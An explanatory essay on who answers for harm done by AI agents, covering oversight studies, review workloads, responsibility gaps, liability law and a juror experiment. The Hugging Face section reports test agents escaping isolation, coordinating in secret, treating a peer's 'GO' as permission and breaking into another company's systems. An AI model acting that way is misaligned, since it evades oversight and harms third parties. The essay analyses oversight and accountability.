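Oversight helps under some conditions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Where people alone outperformed the AI, though, the combination tended to beat both. The experiments measured joint performance in general, not only oversight, but they suggest that an overseer helps most when they have information that the system lacks. The café owner might well have known that the rival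 passed its hygiene inspection, while the firm's employee probably didn't.

The design of the check matters too. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that sells convenience has little reason to use them.

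### Approving, interrupting and looking away

The most detailed field data on AI agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covered its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on full automatic approval. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%.

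Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets these findings as a shift from approval to live supervision as people learn the tool.

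That is plausible, but the figures could also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however attentive the user is, as Anthropic acknowledges. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many harmful acts users failed to stop in the other 91% of turns.

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 individual actions by its other customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest goals and 67% for the most complex ones, so people were less involved in the work that is hardest to check. The true shares are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Programming made up nearly half of the sample. A programmer can test code before releasing it, but no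 comparable test exists for a statement about a rival café.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of permission requests. This suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because an attentive person would also approve 93 of every 100 requests if 93 were harmless. To judge how carefully users review requests, one would need to know what share of the harmful ones they approved.

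The programmer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, because of "confirmation fatigue". He prefers automatic checks on the agent's actions, but notes that Anthropic's version would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Anthropic argues against laws requiring a person to approve every act, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

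### Fourteen seconds for each action

Suppose an AI agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day and one person must approve all of them. Working without breaks, the person has 14.4 seconds for each action. That may be enough to notice an odd file name, but it isn't enough to check a factual claim. If a proper check takes three minutes, the person can do 160 in a day, or 8% of the total. Checking everything would take 100 hours a day, the work of more than twelve people.

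The firm could have the person check fewer actions more carefully, either by picking 5% at random or by stopping the agent only before irreversible actions. If the share of irreversible actions were the 0.8% that Anthropic measured, there would be 16 a day.

| What the person checks | Actions a day | Time for each | Chance that one particular harmful action gets a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 14.4 seconds | 100% |
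| A random 5% | 100 | 4.8 minutes | 5% |
| Irreversible actions only | 16 | 30 minutes | 100% if the software recognises it as irreversible, otherwise 0% |

Random sampling works well for detecting repeated harmful actions but poorly for stopping a single one. If ten of the day's 2,000 actions were harmful, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. With 60 harmful actions, the chance would be about 95%. But a sample taken at the end of the day finds harmful actions only after they have done their damage.

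Requiring approval for irreversible actions lets a person intervene before harm occurs and leaves them time to think. At five minutes each, the 16 decisions would take 80 minutes. The weak point is the software's sorting of actions. If it failed to recognise one irreversible action in eight, two a day would go ahead without anybody seeing them. A marketing agent would also have a larger share of consequential actions than a programming one, since its purpose is to publish. If that share were 5%, the person would have 4.8 minutes for each of 100 decisions, still twenty times as long as if they checked everything.

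### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the reviewer who has 14.4 seconds for each action approves one that ruins somebody. The log will show the reviewer's name, the time and the word "approved", and people will be tempted to blame the reviewer.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little real control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The operators had the authority and means to act, but their information was wrong.

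The remedy is to match responsibility to the ability and authority to act. Jarmak applies the same rule to companies that use coding agents, assigning responsibility only where control exists. This protects overseers who lack the power to act, but an organisation can't avoid responsibility by giving nobody that power, because whoever could have arranged proper oversight had control over that decision.

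It can be hard to tell a scapegoat from a careless overseer. In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. American crash investigators concluded that the operator would probably have avoided the crash by paying attention. They also faulted Uber for doing too little about the boredom and misplaced trust that set in when people supervise a machine that nearly always works. The operator could have put the phone away, but Uber controlled the conditions that made inattention likely.

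### Overseeing an agent before it acts

As agents become more reliable, this boredom becomes harder to avoid. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 20,000 is harmful, a harmful action will occur about every ten working days. With each uneventful day, the overseer sees less need to watch, and is partly right, because each action is safer. But if the firm responds by giving the agent ten times as much work, harmful actions will be as frequent as they would be from an agent ten times less reliable with the original workload, and the overseer will be less attentive.

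Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this problem the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because people don't have to watch it, but the less they watch, the more accountability depends on the software and procedures around the agent. They examined 63 public papers and documents about such systems to see which safeguards the makers describe. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only six clearly showed where the system pauses for a check, two showed how to recover from a mistake, and one showed how somebody could challenge the result. Companies may have safeguards that they don't publish, and the sample favoured detailed documents, so the study shows what outsiders can see, not how well the systems work. Still, a log showing that the poster was published would be little use to the rival café if the café had nobody to complain to.

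Shi and DiFranzo would have the system pause for approval before acts that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an act affects someone other than the user. All three conditions apply to publishing a claim about another business. Shi and DiFranzo don't recommend asking for approval more often, because people get used to clicking.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing more of the oversight before the agent starts. Its example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she only looked at monthly patterns, she would learn too late that the agent had offended a colleague or revealed unpublished results. The paper proposes that she write a "normative agenda", a set of rules, limits, values and conditions under which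 the agent must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects the agent's actions and stated reasons, and revises the agenda.

Anticipatory oversight builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of supervising automation, in which a person plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes and learns from the result. People are worst at monitoring because their attention fades, so anticipatory oversight emphasizes planning and teaching before the task and learning after it. A human assistant would pick up a research group's unwritten norms from training and conversation. An AI agent may not, so its user has to make them explicit.

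This is mostly configuration, except that the person has to come back. Someone who writes the rules once and never reads the logs has configured the agent but isn't overseeing it. HiddenLayer's tests showed that models sometimes break written rules, so an agenda can give its author an illusion of control, a danger that Baum and colleagues discuss. They identify four places where the process can fail: the agenda may be badly written or badly translated into the system, the agent may not comply with it, or the inspection afterwards may fail. Where to look for responsibility depends on which of these failed.

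In their view, a person who sets an agent to work owes an explanation to those it affects, even without having done anything wrong, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. It doesn't imply that the person deserves blame, and it doesn't settle who pays.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and was measuring their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. No person told them to attack Hugging Face.

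OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work alone, found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments.

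The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some refused to take part. One paused over whether it had permission, then continued after another agent posted "GO". It treated that message as authorisation, although nobody with authority over either agent had approved anything.

At ten seconds each, reading 70,000 messages would take a person more than 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Nobody could have followed the whole exchange while it happened. But people at OpenAI did not need to read it all to see that something was wrong, because they had several warnings, which the company's own technical report sets out:

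- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not necessary.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
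- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests. It connected them to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face had by then detected and contained the attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

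OpenAI had information, authority and a working way to stop the tests, but these were spread among different people. The team that saw the message board in May did not lead the response in July. According to OpenAI, those who led it did not know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI also had automatic monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It found afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

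The on-call staff who let the test run on 27 June may have made a mistake, but they were judging one alert without the full history, and the company had not given them clear rules about when to stop. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This shifts the burden of proof from stopping to continuing, which makes the rule much easier for a tired person to follow at night.

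OpenAI said in its first statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that it took seriously its responsibility to identify and prepare for such risks. In August it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and described it as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

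The absence of human direction is a defense against a charge of intent but not against a charge of poor oversight, because OpenAI chose how many agents to run, which monitors to leave off and when to resume. A military commander with that much power and that many warnings would have difficulty avoiding liability under the doctrine of command responsibility. OpenAI's statements did not settle what it owed the affected companies, and California has since sued it over its safeguards.

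### The employee at the dashboard

The employee who could watch the café's agent had a working way to stop it and, presumably, the authority to do so. It is doubtful that the other three needs were met. The dashboard may have shown the poster itself or only a list of completed steps. An employee who saw the poster could have recognised the cartoon character, but could not have told from it whether the rival had failed its inspection, and there was no time to find out before the poster went online.

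So the employee had little control over whether the poster appeared. If the firm blamed them for that, it would be using them as a moral crumple zone. The firm designed the arrangement and could have had the agent save each post as a draft. If the campaign contained 12 posts and each took five minutes to check, somebody could have approved them all in an hour the next morning.

The employee had much more control over how long the poster stayed up. Suppose it appeared at one o'clock, the employee noticed the claim at ten past, and they could have taken it down or phoned someone who could. If they left it there until nine, they are partly accountable for nearly eight hours in which customers read it. If instead the firm had them watching forty clients' agents at once and they never saw it, the firm is accountable for those hours too.

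## Who answers when nobody had enough control?

The marketing firm is the easiest to hold accountable for the poster, mainly because it skipped simple precautions. If it had taken them and the poster had still gone out, the rival café might have found that nobody had enough control under any of the tests.

### Machines that nobody can predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. Traditionally, the maker answers for a machine's defects and the operator for how they use it. Matthias argued that neural networks and similar techniques break this arrangement because the programmer no longer writes the rules the machine follows. The programmer only sets up the process by which the machine learns them, and they may keep changing in use. If nobody can predict what the machine will do, in his view, nobody has enough control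 to be fairly held responsible. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would not cover them.

Unlike the machines Matthias imagined, most generative models don't learn while in use, since their weights stay fixed until somebody updates them. But an AI agent is hard to predict, because its output is partly random and it encounters unfamiliar web pages.

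*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) considers the problem in tort law, which relies on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm. Courts can usually assign liability when either is clearly present. A user who signs a contract drafted by a chatbot is responsible for errors in it, and the maker of a tool for diagnosing one disease can foresee how it may fail. The accountability gap arises when the user has little control and the developer can foresee little.

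Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the idea to war. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system makes choices that its programmers did not dictate. The commander never ordered this attack, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less its choices reflect anyone's orders. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths it causes. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but cannot bear full responsibility.

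### Is there really a gap?

One reply is that people are responsible for what a system does because they decided to deploy it. Someone who sets off fireworks in a dry field can't excuse the damage by saying they couldn't predict where the sparks would land. Sparrow's commander likewise chose to launch a weapon whose behavior no one could predict.

This is a better basis for blaming the commander for the risk than for the outcome. If the commander had good reason to think the aircraft reliable, launching it was at worst a small mistake, not a war crime. Nobody would be at fault to a degree anywhere near proportionate to the soldiers' deaths.

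Whether the mismatch amounts to a gap depends on what we think the machine did. Nobody looks for a culprit when lightning kills people. The bombing seems different because a person who did the same thing would be a murderer, but the aircraft had no guilty mind, so the comparison may be misleading. The poster raises the same puzzle because it reads like a lie about the rival café, although nobody lied.

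Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they arise and why they would be so bad. His doubt is partly persuasive, because a legislature can deal with uncompensated victims and careless firms without finding anybody to blame. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that responsibility covers several practices, such as asking for reasons and demanding amends, and that one of them may fit where blame does not. On this view, total gaps are rarer, but a victim could still receive a full explanation and no money.

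Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, points out that war produced such cases long before it involved machines that learn. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and fires on it, nobody has committed a crime. Heller argues that the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

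Bo accepts in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there is an accountability gap, but disputes that it is inevitable. In a targeting process with many stages, the planner can blame the commander's pressure, the commander can blame the intelligence, and calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole process. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison between autonomous weapon systems (AWS) and soldiers, because good figures on human error in targeting are lacking and human and machine errors cause one another. An Israeli source told +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, just to confirm that the target was a man. If the resulting strike kills the wrong man, both the software and the officer have erred.

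Heller is right that machines did not create the problem. But if Bo is right about its causes, the size of the gap depends largely on how people organise the work, and they can be accountable for that.

### Control as a duty

So far, control has mostly been a condition of accountability, which gives firms a reason to lose it. Control can also be a duty. In that case, whoever puts a risky system into operation owes it to others to keep control of it, and is accountable for knowingly giving that control up.

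This keeps the Control Principle but applies it to an earlier act. The marketing firm did not choose the words on the poster, but it had full control over the decision to let the agent publish alone.

Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* traces the modern criminal version of the idea to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. An American military commission convicted him of failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, without proof that he had ordered them. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice Murphy objected in dissent that American attacks had wrecked Yamashita's ability to command, and that his enemies were now condemning him for the disorder they had caused. The duty is much less fair to a commander who has been stripped of control than to one who abandons it.

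Bo expects war crimes law to move towards this kind of duty as the human role shrinks to supervision. The typical wrong would then be a failure to supervise, and the main question would be whether a person could foresee and understand the risk. Zamani explains that the statute of the International Criminal Court still generally requires intent and knowledge, and that in *Katanga* the court declined to accept foresight of a risk instead. Civil courts, by contrast, usually require only carelessness.

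Zamani also notes that "should have known", the test for commanders, assumes that someone could have understood the system, and many commanders lack the technical knowledge. One answer, which Zamani attributes to Jonathan Kwik, is to train commanders rigorously so that they base decisions on a concrete understanding of the system's limits rather than a vague awareness that something might go wrong. This would make understanding the system part of their duty. It would be unreasonable to expect the café owner to study machine learning before ordering a summer campaign, but a similar duty could reasonably apply to the marketing firm, because offering the agent is its business.

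### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking to hold them accountable for losing control of their own systems. The suit centres on the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits from its experimental models the safeguards it builds into its public ones, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that the agents had got out. It also alleges that the company assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled.

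OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the further allegation that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Under a duty to keep control, each loss of control makes the next harder to excuse, whereas if control were only a condition of accountability, each loss might look like an excuse. For the Hugging Face attack, this reasoning applies only to earlier incidents, because later ones can't show what OpenAI knew in July. Later incidents are still relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters for the court orders California wants.

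California relies on two laws. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. States have brought public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost through those practices. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from those practices.

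OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. California says OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than published material. In an ordinary negligence case, the fact that other laboratories share the problem would be a weak defence. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the trade did not use them. However, California's claims are not for negligence, and no court has yet ruled on them.

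### When nobody knew and nobody could have known

The duty is less useful when people reasonably believed that they had control. Suppose a housing charity uses an AI agent to book repairs. The charity tests it for months, caps the number of jobs it can change in a night, and has staff read a sample of its work. Then an ordinary boiler manual triggers a kind of fault that no researcher has seen, and the agent cancels ten heating repairs in freezing weather. The charity did not knowingly give up control, and no reasonable precaution would have revealed the fault.

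General awareness that AI systems do unexpected things is not enough to blame the charity. If switching the agent on with that awareness counted as accepting the risk, every deployer would answer for everything its system did, and the duty to keep control would amount to liability without fault. Few would call the charity's managers reckless for using a system they had tested so thoroughly.

It may be enough to justify compensation, because the charity chose to use the agent and saves money by doing so, while the tenants had no say in the decision.

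### Can anyone separate the human part from the machine's?

Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law should stop trying to trace harm to its origin, even when people were careless. They describe the behaviour of modern AI agents as "fluid agency", meaning that it is partly random, changes through interaction with the user, and adapts to new settings. In their main example, a user sets the purpose of a report, while a research agent decides which sources to trust and how to organise the findings. The user and the agent adjust to each other until nobody can reliably say which parts came from whom.

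Mukherjee and Chang describe several situations in which it is hard to establish who is liable. A novice who publishes AI-written code may seem to have been in control, even though they had no means of detecting a security flaw in it. Repeated exchanges between user and system can hide who made the decision that caused the harm. A system built to draft contracts may end up forecasting a company's finances, a use its developer never planned for. An employer can also benefit from a hiring agent that drifts into discrimination, although no manager wanted that and agency law does not treat software as an employee. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that American discrimination law already reaches employers who use such tools.

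One proposed remedy, "functional equivalence", would treat human and machine contributions alike when nobody can separate them. Liability would then fall on those best able to manage the risk through design and deployment choices.

The argument is stronger for authorship than for harm. A machine cannot pay compensation, so a court only has to divide the loss among people and organisations, not separate a person's part from the machine's. The harmful feature is also often easier to trace than the whole work, for instance by running the system with and without a certain prompt. Mukherjee and Chang themselves call for statistical methods to estimate how much of a result comes from human prompts. Tracing is hardest where harm builds up slowly, as when a hiring agent adapts to a year of one recruiter's clicks, and the case for a rule that ignores origins is strongest there.

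### Liability without control

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm however careful it was. English defamation law has long worked this way. In 1910 a newspaper lost to a barrister called Artemus Jones after printing a comic story about a character of the same name, whom its writer had apparently made up. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, although a manufacturer can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence might apply to the charity's boiler manual.

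*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. A court could still apply existing product law to these products. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the state's suit, filed in June, includes a strict liability claim.

Mukherjee and Chang propose different schemes for different kinds of harm. In high-impact fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and broader liability for the enterprises that deploy AI, extending the enterprise-risk reasoning in employment cases. Organisations that could prove careful testing and monitoring would owe less. For common, minor harms, they suggest no-fault funds modelled on the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for that programme,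 and claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand has run a broader scheme since 1974 that covers almost every kind of accidental injury and in return largely bars victims from suing for compensation.

These funds work best for harms that officials can recognise and price, such as a broken leg, which has a typical cost. A café that loses customers over a false poster would have to prove how many stayed away because of it, which would bring back much of the argument about causes.

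The main objection to dropping control as a condition for accountability is that people will stop bothering to keep it. In a hypothetical example, a human check costs the marketing firm $5 per poster and cuts the chance of a $10,000 harm from 1% to 0.2%, which reduces the expected loss per poster from $100 to $20.

- If the firm must pay for all harm, the check saves it $80 for $5, so it checks.
- If the firm pays a flat $20 per poster into a no-fault fund, checking saves it nothing.
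- If the firm is strictly liable but owns only $500, it can't lose more than that. The check then saves it 0.8% of $500, which is $4, and a firm that cares only about money won't spend $5.

The objection therefore holds for flat levies and for firms with almost no money, but it is mostly wrong about strict liability for firms that can pay. Strict liability even removes one bad incentive, because a firm can't reduce what it owes by giving up the power to intervene. Fault-based rules have their own weakness, since a firm needs to take only the precautions a court is likely to ask about.

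Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, could pay the people harmed by the firm that owns only $500. It preserves the firm's incentive to check only if insurers charge less to firms that do. Insurers need loss records to set such prices, and few exist for AI agents. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A small firm may therefore wrongly believe that its insurance covers its agent's mistakes.

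California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, in force since January 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person was at fault. The victim must still prove whatever the claim requires, which for negligence includes carelessness. The law also doesn't specify what jurors should do if they think the machine was to blame.

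### What jurors do with the machine's share

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of 199 Americans, recruited online, who all had at least a bachelor's degree. The team excluded 13 other people who finished the study but had failed attention checks or appeared to have used AI.

Each participant judged two of four invented cases in which a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow site, and it deleted old data from the web server he shared with a shop owner. Most of the data belonged to the shop owner, who managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. The other cases involved a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, dieting advice that led to kidney damage, and a novel that leaked after an editor uploaded it.

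The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on lack of care, causation and foreseeability. They then went through three rounds:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system.
2. They divided it again after learning that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault.
3. They learned how fault turns into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

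Of the 190 people whose first-round answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. It received fault in 97 of 389 usable judgments (25%). People blamed it more often in the two cases where the company had also helped cause the harm (40% for the novel and 37% for the deleted data) than in those where the company had not (16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet). Blame for the system was only weakly correlated with how much agency (0.12) and feeling (0.11) people attributed to AI.

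Three participants started with identical figures for the novel, giving the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. In the second round, one moved the AI system's 15% to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which left the company with less fault than before.

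Assuming the company should absorb the machine's whole share, some of that share went to the victim or the user instead in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31, and both in 17. Someone who thinks proportional scaling is fair would count only the shifts beyond it, which occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The higher figure therefore depends on a moral view about companies, and the lower one is based on only 26 answers. Neither comes from a real jury, whose members would hear lawyers and deliberate together.

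The participants also cared about control. In the second round, they usually gave more fault to parties that had both a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. When one party had more of these two features than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault.

In the third round, a third of the participants learned rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The others learned a rule with a cliff, such as denying a victim any money at 50% fault. Few changed their findings to avoid a cliff. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not know about it. Across all the rules, the estimated shift was 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50%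 to 49%, gave the same reasons as before, and did not mention the money.

### How a victim can lose everything

Many American states deny any compensation to a victim who bears more than half the fault, so excluding the AI system when dividing fault can leave a victim with nothing. In another invented case, jurors find the victim 40% at fault, the user 30% and the AI system 30%, and find no fault in the company that deployed it. If the AI system is excluded and the other shares stay in proportion, the victim's share rises to 40/70, or 57%, and the user's to 30/70, or 43%. A victim who lost $100,000 would then get nothing, even though their conduct hasn't changed.

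| Who takes the AI system's 30% | Victim | User | Company | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim and user, in proportion | 57% | 43% | 0% | Nothing |
| User | 40% | 60% | 0% | $60,000, if the user can pay |
| Company | 40% | 30% | 30% | $60,000, if both can pay |

A victim assigned v% of the fault ends up with more than 50% after proportional scaling if v is greater than (100 − a)/2, where a is the AI system's percentage. If jurors would have assigned 30% to the AI system, any victim with more than 35% of the fault recovers nothing. The more fault jurors would have assigned to the system, the less fault of their own it takes for victims to lose their recovery.

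If a human employee had done the damage, the law would add the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer past the state's 60% threshold for paying all of the victim's compensation. Applying the same rule to AI systems would produce the last row of the table. One participant reasoned similarly, writing that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

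Nguyen and colleagues make a narrower proposal that where several careless parties deployed or used an AI system, the victim could collect the whole compensation from any one of them. This would help victims when the user has no money. It would not help the victim in the first row, because the company there was not careless, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't help when the blame passes to the victim alone.

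The rival café did nothing wrong, so no such bar applies to it. The café owner is more at risk from the same arithmetic. Suppose that jurors would put 40% of the fault for the poster on the AI agent, 40% on the marketing firm and 20% on the owner, and that the rival lost $30,000. If the agent is left out and the other shares are scaled up proportionally, the firm bears 67% and the owner 33%, so the owner owes $10,000 instead of $6,000 for the same one-line prompt. If the firm answered for its agent as it does for its staff, it would owe $24,000 and the owner $6,000. In California, AB 316 would stop the firm from arguing in its defense that the agent acted by itself, but the firm could still tell the jury that the owner should have asked to see the posters first.
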